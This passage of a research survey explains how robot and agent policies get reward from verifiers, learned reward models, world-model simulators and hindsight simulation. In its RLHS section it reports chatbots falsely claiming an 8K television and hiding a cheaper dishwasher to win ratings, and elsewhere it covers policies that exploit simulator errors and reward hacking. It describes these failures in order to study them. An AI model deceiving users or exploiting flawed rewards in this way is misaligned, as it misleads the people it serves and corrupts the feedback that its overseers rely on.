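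RECAP then trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad. During training, a short text input marks each action's advantage as positive or negative, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for the task. When the robot later works by itself, the input is always "positive", which steers the policy towards the better actions. When the policy was trained on the same data with either of two more-standard methods, the robot completed far fewer folds per hour.

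In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot is about to fail. RECAP marks all the operator's actions as positive, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts' corrections are always good. Amin and colleagues concede that the assumption isn't quite true, because taking over disrupts the task and the quality of corrections varies. They use corrections to deal with large mistakes and improve finer points, such as speed, through the robot's own attempts.

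The main measure is the number of successful tasks per hour. Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled this number for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Outcome labels were enough for some of these gains. When folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included corrections. Output fell after the first round and reached twice the original level after the second. This result doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the labels.

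The rule about collars was the subject of a more specific experiment. The researchers laid a T-shirt out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, the robot passed the strict test 97% of the time. This is good evidence that changing the success test can remove a particular fault, provided someone has noticed the fault and written it into the test.

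People still had to label the results and reset the scene. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops, again with an operator who steps in when the robot makes a mistake.

### Programs that check the result

When an agent works on a computer, a program called a verifier can measure the outcome. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. For office software, a script can inspect the finished file. One task in *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet named "Sheet2", and a script can check whether the sheet exists and contains the column. Researchers call rewards based on these checks verifiable. A check is very easy to repeat and normally gives the same result each time.

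The check may still be wrong. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices and equations, which people can write correctly in many ways. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker, math-verify, and OpenAI's language model o3 gave different verdicts on whether an answer matched the reference. Human judges found o3 right in 94% of them. The cases exclude answers on which the two agreed, so they don't give either checker's overall error rate, but they do show that fixed rules work poorly on complicated answers.

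A verifier can check answers correctly and still reward the wrong skill. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of multiple-choice problems, o3's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some decline is expected because open questions are harder. But in one example, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and got the answer wrong. A verifier that checks only the chosen option gives this shortcut the same reward as a full derivation.

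Aggarwal and colleagues use verifiers to train a reward model, which can then score answers that no program can check. They first reward a language model for judging checkable answers correctly, then use its comparisons of several answers to train another model. They report that this worked better than rule-based verifiers or reward models that output a single score.

### A reward model trained alongside the policy

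Wang and colleagues combined a verifier with a learned reward model and trained the reward model together with the policy. Their main tests used OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates ordinary computer programs and scripts written by people check the results. The reward for step i is

Rᵢ = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3

where O is 1 if the script passes the finished task and −1 if it doesn't. Each S is one of three separate verdicts from the reward model, 1 for a useful step and −1 for a useless or mistaken one. In a failed attempt, a step with three good verdicts gets 0 and a step with three bad ones gets −2, so the policy can still learn from the better parts of a failure.

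The reward model is also rewarded. Each verdict S receives S × Rᵢ, which is positive when the verdict agrees with the combined score. Rᵢ is never negative in a successful attempt, so a verdict of "good" is never penalized there. Likewise, a verdict of "bad" is never penalized in a failed attempt. The reward model therefore learns partly to predict whether attempts succeed. When an attempt contains a sensible step but later fails for another reason, the reward model is trained to call that step bad, unless enough successful attempts contain similar steps.

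The policy and the reward model started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an openly available vision-language model. Each update used eight attempts at each of 12 tasks, with at most 30 actions per attempt. A third model rewrote tasks that had become too easy or remained too hard.

The policy's success rate rose from 40.4% to 52.1% on the 230 tasks it was trained on, and from 16.1% to 21.3% on 139 tasks from categories left out of training. Most of the gain on the training tasks came from using the combined reward with a fixed reward model, which alone raised the success rate to 48.3%. Training the reward model as well added 1.3 points, and rewriting the tasks added another 2.5.

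Wang and colleagues also claim that a policy trained only on the trained reward model's verdicts on steps did better than one trained only on script outcomes. They show this as training curves and give no final scores. The first policy still relied on the scripts indirectly, because the reward model had learned from their outcomes. It also received a verdict on every step, while the second received only one per attempt, so its advantage may come from more frequent feedback rather than better judgement. That seems plausible, since the reward model's verdicts predicted the outcome of an attempt only 60.4% of the time after training (up from 55.2%).

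The same method can produce new verifiers. In coding tasks, the reward model wrote unit tests and earned reward for tests that accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones. On one benchmark, the share of its tests that were correct rose from 27.8% to 78.9%. Only 48.5% also rejected every faulty program.

### Noise, delay and side effects

Errors in a success test do the most damage early in training. Suppose a test passes every success and one failure in ten. If the policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the test rewards those 10 and 9 of the 90 failures, so almost half of the rewards are undeserved. Once the policy succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, only 2 of the 82 rewards are undeserved.

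If such errors are equally likely for all failures, they slow learning without changing its direction. In this example, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.9p, where p is the true success rate, so the reward still rises whenever p does. But if the test passes nearly all attempts that open the wrong drawer and no other failures, opening the wrong drawer earns almost as much reward as success, and more data won't help.

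Delay can make an outcome almost useless as reward. In Amin and colleagues' espresso task, the robot has to lock the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into the machine. An attempt succeeds if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as a spill. If the robot locks the portafilter too tightly, a seal might wear out a month later. By then every attempt would already be labeled a success or failure, and several versions of the policy may have used the machine, so it would be hard to tell which actions caused the damage.

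Scoring every frame of a video would not reveal the excess force. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grip stability, and may miss the failures they cause until something visible happens. They also did not train it to recognise dangerous states. They suggest adding another head trained on safety labels, but people would have to collect and label examples of the situations the robot should avoid.

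## Can a simulated environment supply reward?

A robot has to make an attempt before a sensor or a person can label it, and someone often has to reset the scene afterwards. A simulator avoids both steps by predicting what would follow from the policy's actions. A program or network then scores the prediction. A mistake in the prediction or the score can reward behaviour that fails on the real robot.

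### Three kinds of simulator

In a hand-built simulator, engineers describe the shape, weight and joints of every object, and a physics engine calculates how the objects move. The simulator stores each object's position, so it can calculate the reward directly from those positions, as with the 54 mm drawer test. This reward is exact, but the policy may succeed too rarely to learn from it. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy in SIMPLER, a hand-built copy of real robot setups. The policy often moved in the right direction but seldom finished any task except closing a drawer, so the researchers rewarded partial progress at each step as well as completion.

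A learned video world model generates the next frames from the preceding frames and the robot's planned actions. It learns from recordings, so nobody has to model each object by hand. However, a generated video doesn't store the drawer's position, so a program can't read it to compute the reward. Either a separate network must score the video, or the world model must predict a reward along with the frames.

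For agents that use computers, a language model can stand in for a website or program. It takes a text description of the current page and the agent's action, and it writes a description of the next page together with a reward. (Language models can also simulate users, which is a separate task.)

### One training cycle

Researchers call the rollouts that a world model generates "imagined". Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, combined imagined and real rollouts to train a robot arm on five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts into a bowl. One cycle has six steps:

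1. The current policy makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task, and the researchers label each attempt a success or a failure when they reset the scene.
2. They train an existing video world model further on these attempts, mixed with its original training data so that it doesn't overfit. In the first round, they also train a vision-language model to judge success from the labelled videos.
3. The policy acts inside the world model. From a real first frame, the policy chooses a short series of actions, the world model generates the resulting frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose again. This produces 500 imagined rollouts for each kind of task.
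4. The judge takes 16 frames from each imagined rollout and accepts it as a success if the probability of the answer "yes" exceeds 0.8.
5. The policy learns to imitate the successful rollouts, both real and imagined.
6. The updated policy returns to the real robot and makes the next 50 attempts.

The imitation in step 5 ignores failed rollouts. Many other methods use reinforcement learning at this point, so that failures count against the actions that led to them. Sharma and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the policy several times from the same first frame and compares the rewards. The advantage of rollout k is

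Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of 1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If the world model generated one of those successes by mistake, training strengthens the actions behind it just as much as the actions behind the real success.

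### Rewards from generated video

Sharma and colleagues started with OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions, and had trained it to imitate demonstrations. Their world model, trained on existing robot recordings, simulated rollouts of up to 40 steps, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each one a reward of 1 for completing the task or 0 for failing. Reinforcement learning needed no new attempts on a real robot. They then tested the policies on a real robot arm, and the table gives success rates with standard errors.

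| Task | Imitation only | Imitation plus imagined successes | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Eggplant into sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Eggplant into basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

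The gains on the eggplant tasks are far too large to be luck. The comparison with SIMPLER is harder to interpret, because the two training runs used different rewards and different sets of tasks. SIMPLER had a clear advantage because its training included digital copies of the four test setups, while the world-model training left those tasks out, but it still did worse on three of the four. A world model can evidently beat a hand-built simulator, but it is unclear from this experiment whether better physics, the reward or the choice of tasks made the difference.

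Sharma and colleagues also added distracting objects, new instructions and extra tasks to training. The success rate rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but they measured these rates inside the world model. A policy that had learned to exploit the world model's errors would also score well there. They had dropped the KL penalty, a term that might have limited such exploitation.

On the real robot, extra training from the test scene's first frame raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, though performance on other tasks generally fell. Updating the world model with about 100 real trajectories for each of the four tasks, then training in it again, raised success at closing the drawer to 95%.

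GPT-4o can misjudge a video, and it has no way to check whether the events in the video would really have happened. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, instead trained one network to predict frames and success together. They added a small output network, the reward head, which takes the world model's internal representation of the generated frames and outputs a reward for each step. The training loss is

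loss = L(video) + λ · Σ(r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t, rₜ is the recorded one, and λ sets how much reward errors count. Training on both terms also improved the videos. On two simulated tasks, 92% and 90% of the generated videos ended with the correct outcome, compared with 68% and 70% without the reward head.

The reward head was more accurate than a separate judge that had not been trained on the task. On the same generated frames, it matched the real outcome in 88% to 94% of samples, compared with 58% to 84% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The difference mattered less in training, where policies trained on two simulated tasks with a vision-language judge succeeded only about 4 percentage points less often than those trained with the reward head.

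Liu and colleagues first trained the world model on 35,000 trajectories from a hand-built simulator, then on roughly 50 successful and 50 failed trajectories for each real task. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the policy's success rate from 13.3% to 36.7% for placing a cup on a plate, and from 26.7% to 40.0% for pushing a cube into a dustpan. They then recorded the improved policy's real attempts, refitted the world model and trained the policy again, which raised the rates to 50.0% and 53.3%. Each rate is based on 30 trials, so successes on the cup task rose from 4 to 15 overall. The second round started again from the initial policy, so the further gain came from the improved world model, not from longer training.

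After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model wrongly predicted the result of that movement. The new recordings helped correct this error. So even a world model with its own reward output needs real attempts by the policy it is training.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark whose hand-built simulator stood in for the real environment. Policies trained in the world model succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts on six tasks. Policies trained directly in the simulator averaged 98% to 99% over the wider groups that contained those tasks, so using a world model lowered success rates only slightly. But the tasks were short, about 220 frames each. Beyond about 300 frames the generated video became too blurry, and the researchers left longer tasks for future work. Generating video is also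 fairly slow. A batch of 24-frame clips took about six seconds, and training on one task took 25 to 35 hours.

### Websites written by a language model

Generating text takes much less compute than generating video. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, in which a language model replaces a shopping site, other websites or a simulated household. For a shop, the model lists the elements on the page, without the page's code or formatting.

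At each step, the language model receives the task, everything that has happened so far and some similar past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. It writes an explanation of what the agent's action should cause, then the next state and a reward. The reward is 1 at the final step if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on recorded transitions and explanations of them written by another language model.

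DreamGym also generates variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because GRPO cannot learn from a task when every attempt earns the same reward. Without these new tasks, the success rate on WebShop, the shopping benchmark, was 6.6 points lower.

The table gives success rates for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. Both kinds of reinforcement learning used GRPO.

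| Training | Real transitions for the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld (household) | WebArena (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning in the original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the original environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The zero excludes the recorded transitions used to train the simulator. Fairly few of these were needed, since 10,000 were enough for a WebShop agent to exceed 50%.

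Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison with three language models and two learning algorithms. On ALFWorld, training only in DreamGym always did worse than training on 80,000 real transitions, by 2 to 9 points. Training in DreamGym and then on 5,000 real transitions beat training on 80,000 real transitions alone in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, and fell short by at most 1.2 points in the other three. This is good evidence for using a text simulator to prepare an agent for real training, but weaker evidence for using one to replace real training entirely.

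The paper's text reports a success rate above 30% on WebArena, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym. These agents still did better than those trained by reinforcement learning on the original sites, which are slow and difficult to reset, where success rates were 4.8% to 7.3%.

The experiments also don't measure how often DreamGym's reward is right. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate 100 trajectories for qualities such as consistency and factual accuracy. A trajectory can score well on these and still end with a purchase that the real shop would have refused.

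### The reward gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap for a policy π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψ is a measure of performance, such as the success rate, in simulation (s) and in reality (r). For the initial drawer policy, the gap was 6.4 points. They attribute the gap to differences in what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the environment responds and what earns reward.

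In their account, a reward gap can arise when the simulator's reward omits part of the real objective. For example, a simulated web tool may respond instantly and cost nothing, so the agent has no reason to avoid slow or expensive tools. The other differences can also cause a reward gap by changing the outcome that the reward depends on.

They describe the reward gap only in words, but we can write it as a formula for a single series of actions. Let τ be the real rollout and τ̂ the simulated one. Let r̂ be the simulator's score and r\* the reward that a rollout deserves. Then

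r̂(τ̂) − r\*(τ) = [r̂(τ̂) − r\*(τ̂)] + [r\*(τ̂) − r\*(τ)]

The left-hand bracket is the scoring error, such as a judge approving a video in which the drawer stays shut. The right-hand bracket is the prediction error, such as a video showing the drawer opening when the real gripper would have missed the handle. A more accurate judge reduces only the scoring error, because even a perfect judge will approve a video that wrongly shows the drawer opening.

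To measure the prediction error, Guo and colleagues took 50 short recordings of the robot handling an object and replayed the same actions in a world model that they had fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations. The real robot had succeeded in 30 cases and failed in 20. The world model generated a success for 28 of the real successes and 11 of the real failures, a total of 39. Its success rate was therefore 78%, compared with 60% in reality. This 18-point gap understates the prediction error, because the world model also turned two real successes into failures, which offset two of the false successes.

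### Why failures become successes

Demonstrations usually show an expert doing the task properly, so in nearly every recording of a gripper closing around a cup, the cup then rises. A world model can reproduce these recordings accurately without learning how far off-centre the gripper can be before the cup slips. When a policy closes the gripper slightly too far to the left, the training data still bias the model towards generating a video of the cup rising.

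The *World-VLA-Loop* experiments support this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that Cosmos-Predict 2, the video model they built on, often generated videos of success after slightly wrong actions. When they left near-misses out of their own training data, the share of videos with the correct outcome fell from 90–92% to 54–66%.

Weak policies benefit most from this bias, because they often make mistakes that experts don't. In *PAVXploreRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the bias without recording more failures. They also trained the world model on altered versions of experts' actions, for example with the timing shifted by up to 0.6 seconds. No real video of these altered actions existed, so they scored the generated frames with another learned predictor, V-JEPA 2. They report that the world model then overestimated policies less. However, they had fitted V-JEPA 2 to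 the same kind of expert data, so it may share some of the bias.

Two other effects make the errors worse. The world model generates each new set of frames partly from its own earlier frames, so early mistakes carry forward. The policy also changes during training, and its new behaviour may differ from anything in the world model's data. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result of this mismatch, success in imagined rollouts could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind.

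### Adding failures and shortening rollouts

A direct remedy is to train the world model on the policy's own attempts, including the failures. When Guo and colleagues did this, the world model wrongly predicted success for 1 of 20 failed interactions, down from 11. It also correctly predicted slightly fewer of the 30 real successes, 26 instead of 28. If the same rates applied to complete attempts by a policy that succeeds 46% of the time, the share of predicted successes that were false would fall from about 41% to 6%.

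The judge was also too lenient. In a sample of 40 trajectories, it approved 8 of the 18 failures when it answered only yes or no. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced these false approvals.

After two rounds, with 100 real attempts at each kind of task, the average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the real successes from the same number of attempts raised it to 75.2%, so the imagined rollouts added 11.6 percentage points. They helped most with drawing a circle, the hardest task, where success was 78% with them and 56% without.

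In *World-Gymnast*, imitating imagined successes hardly helped. Sharma and colleagues did not refit their world model to the policy's real failures, which may explain the difference, although the robots and tasks also differed.

Guo and colleagues' method still needs people to label attempts and reset the scene for every new kind of task, and five kinds of task are too few to tell how well it scales. Its judge learned only from the first round's labels, but later policies may fail in new ways. Any failure that the judge mistakes for a success has the same weight in training as a real success.

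Jiang and colleagues instead limit how much training depends on long imagined rollouts. An ordinary imagined rollout starts from the first frame of an attempt, so the video may already be wrong by the time the gripper reaches the object. WoVR starts some rollouts from real frames recorded shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. The world model receives four of these frames and the first frame of the attempt, which helps keep the background and objects stable. It then generates only the part of the task that decides the outcome.

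They also refit the world model once during training. For each group of ten LIBERO tasks, they first used 1,500 attempts by the initial policy, then added 1,000 by the improved policy. LIBERO's simulator again took the place of the real environment. A small network classified each generated frame as a success or not. A more detailed progress score sped up early learning, but final success was similar and rollouts were about three times slower.

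For policies first trained on very few demonstrations, average success across four groups of tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in the LIBERO simulator, with the same 2,500 attempts per group, reached 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies in a video world model, reached 50.9%.

On two of the four groups, Jiang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered:

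| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 attempts by the initial policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 attempts by the initial policy | 77.5% |
| Full data, but every rollout starts from the first frame | 79.7% |
| Full method | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement came simply from training in the world model. Adding 1,000 attempts by the initial policy gained 1.7 points, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy gained 6.7. Shortening the rollouts by starting them later gained another 2.8. Fresh data from the improved policy therefore helped more than shorter rollouts did, at least on these tasks.

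On real robots, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper. WMPO reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. WoVR's advantage over WMPO varied by task. For opening a drawer with the Franka arm, WoVR succeeded in 19 of 30 trials and WMPO in 18.

Jiang and colleagues choose one starting point for each task, based on where the initial policy tends to fail. If training fixes that failure and another appears earlier in the task, rollouts from the chosen point won't include it. They also give no mathematical limit on how much worse a policy can become by learning from false successes. Their real-world tests cover only tabletop tasks, and they expect errors to grow in longer tasks or on robots that move around. General defences against exploited rewards may help, but they won't correct the world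 model's predictions of what happens when a gripper misses.

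## Can simulated consequences and simulated users improve the feedback?

Someone who rates advice straight after receiving it is rating a prediction of how things will turn out, and the advice has already influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that built Robometer) gives the example of a simulated shopper who wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot recommends a $1,010 set and claims that it has 8K resolution, although the product record doesn't specify the resolution. The shopper chooses that set. A rating at this point would probably be high, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to reward false reassurance.

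In the earlier example of the failed installation, the assistant hid evidence that already existed. Here, even a rater who reads the whole conversation cannot see the consequences, because they haven't happened yet. One solution is to ask for feedback again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for judgements that account for how users' views change as consequences unfold. But waiting is slow, and some users would have to live with bad advice before anyone could learn from it. Simulating the consequences avoids both problems if the simulation is good enough.

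### Rating with hindsight

The method that Liang and colleagues propose, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), puts two simulated steps between the advice and the rating:

1. A customer asks the assistant about some products, and the assistant answers.
2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model predicts the result, for example whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
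4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the result gives feedback.

The evaluator compares two such conversations, as if the customer had visited two shops, and picks the more satisfactory one. These choices can train a reward model in the usual way.

To explain why the extra steps help, Liang and colleagues define two values. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and let s be the actual state of the world, including what each television can do. EU(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state s and the customer acts on z. Then

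foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

In both cases, the conversation can change what the customer buys. Under the foresight value, it can also change how good the purchase seems, which gives the assistant an incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 30% of televisions with no stated resolution turn out to have 8K. For a customer who wants 8K, buying an 8K set is worth 1, buying any other set is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that the set has 8K, the customer is 95% sure and buys it. The claim's foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so immediate feedback rates it higher than honesty. Its hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so feedback with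 hindsight rates honesty higher.

The world model doesn't have to be exactly right. If it estimates the probability at 40% instead of 30%, the false claim is worth −0.2 and still loses. But the assistant must not be able to raise this estimate by making bolder claims, so the simulated result must depend on what the assistant said only through the customer's decision. When the world model is a language model, engineers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt, because a model that had read the sales pitch might well predict that the customer would be delighted with the purchase.

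But independence doesn't make every error harmless. If the world model's probability were 60%, the false claim would score 0.2, more than honesty. An assistant trained on that feedback could learn to steer customers towards whatever the world model overrates.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that cutting it off after N steps can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

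γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. This bound covers only the consequences that the simulation leaves out, not mistakes in the ones it includes.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each customer had one requirement and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of eight features for each product. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small by current standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the world model and the evaluator. For each task it produced 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

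The researchers measured what the customer really gained as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable set costs $1,438 therefore gets 0.77.

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. When the evaluator found out whether the chosen product met the requirement, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18.

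The researchers also trained the same assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Immediate feedback did less damage this way, with a utility of −0.51, while hindsight feedback again gave 0.18. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward seems to have exploited the flawed ratings more thoroughly.

Another test supports the claim about inaccurate world models. When the much weaker Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, utility under reinforcement learning was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the larger model. But the task was easy to simulate because the result depended on a few listed features. Predicting whether someone will benefit from a course of study would be much harder.

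The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Each person took the role of a customer in one of ten scenarios and rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether their product was suitable. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the regret rate is the share who returned it.

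| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one was far more likely to mislead its users. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss such a difference, and that hindsight training can help real people on this kind of task. It is weaker evidence about rating simulated results, because no person supplied the training feedback. The participants also saw true results, for purchases that cost them nothing.

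To check their simulated evaluator, Llama-3.1-70B, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are so few that a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match it in all ten in about one sample in twenty.

Hindsight that covers only the chosen product can also allow deception. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and the simulated result confirmed that the racks were adjustable. The evaluator would have needed to see the other products to discover the omission. When Liang and colleagues tested hindsight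 that included the other products, utility and satisfaction rose together.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

A simulator can also generate behaviour for people to judge before any agent tries it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, ReQueST, designed to teach a reward model about dangerous states without sending an agent into them.

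The researchers first record some exploration of the environment and train a model that predicts what actions will lead to. They then use this model to construct a hypothetical trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a person's label would be, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned model, and λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. Their method uses four versions of J, each of which selects a different kind of trajectory:

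- **Uncertain:** several reward models disagree about it.
- **High reward:** the current reward model likes it, perhaps wrongly.
- **Low reward:** the current reward model considers it bad or dangerous.
- **Novel:** it differs from everything labelled so far.

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the researchers retrain the reward models and repeat. The high-reward trajectories are especially useful because they can expose reward hacking before an agent acts on it. If the reward model gives high scores to driving across the grass, the user sees a simulated car doing so and can correct the mistake.

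Reddy and colleagues tested their reward model in a simple navigation task, where the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. The reward model detected 100% of unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which collected labels only on behaviour in the training environment, detected none of the unsafe states and produced agents that failed 75% of the time. The task made this contrast likely, since an agent in the training corner would rarely come across the trap. Reddy and colleagues' method also worked with λ = 0, which allows trajectories that the agent could not physically follow.

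A car-racing game was a better test of realistic simulation. ReQueST again beat both comparison methods, and in this game it did best when every trajectory had to be possible under the learned model. But a program supplied the labels in all these experiments, and the random actions used for exploration could themselves have led to unsafe states.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) dealt with both weaknesses. The agent's task was to eat three apples in a simple 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid its unsafe parts. The researchers trained a video model on these recordings and used it to generate short clips. In another ten hours, contractors drew a curve for each of 700 clips to show how the reward should rise and fall.

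The resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the contractors' mistakes caused all the remaining ones. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of those mistakes and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe.

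Human feedback wasn't enough by itself in this early combination of learned and programmed reward. The contractors drew the reward according to the distance to the nearest apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand beside it. The researchers noticed this and fixed it by adding a hand-written bonus of 100 points when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

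These are older results in simple virtual worlds, and video models have improved a great deal since. But however good the video is, the method still assumes that people can recognise danger, or at least recognise that it is near. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe and unsafe states differ very little. They suggest training the model on dropped plastic cups, in the hope that it generalises.

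### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of the user, which is now common when researchers train or test conversational agents. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat such a simulated user as a kind of world model, one that predicts a person's next reply as others predict the next web page. They also note that predictions in text rarely have a single correct answer. A customer might reply to the same question in many believable ways, so errors are harder to spot than in a video that shows a closed drawer as open.

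Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these errors by comparing 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, who are normally played by a language model. The people and the models played the same roles with the same agent.

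They summarise the comparison in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The four D terms cover style of communication, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature of behaviour, the researchers calculate

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one, and they average the results within each D term. For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns and people did in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48. ECE is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, after sorting the tasks by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

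Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated customers were generally too polite and too helpful. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one task, a person typed a name and postcode and gave further details only when the agent asked, taking eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

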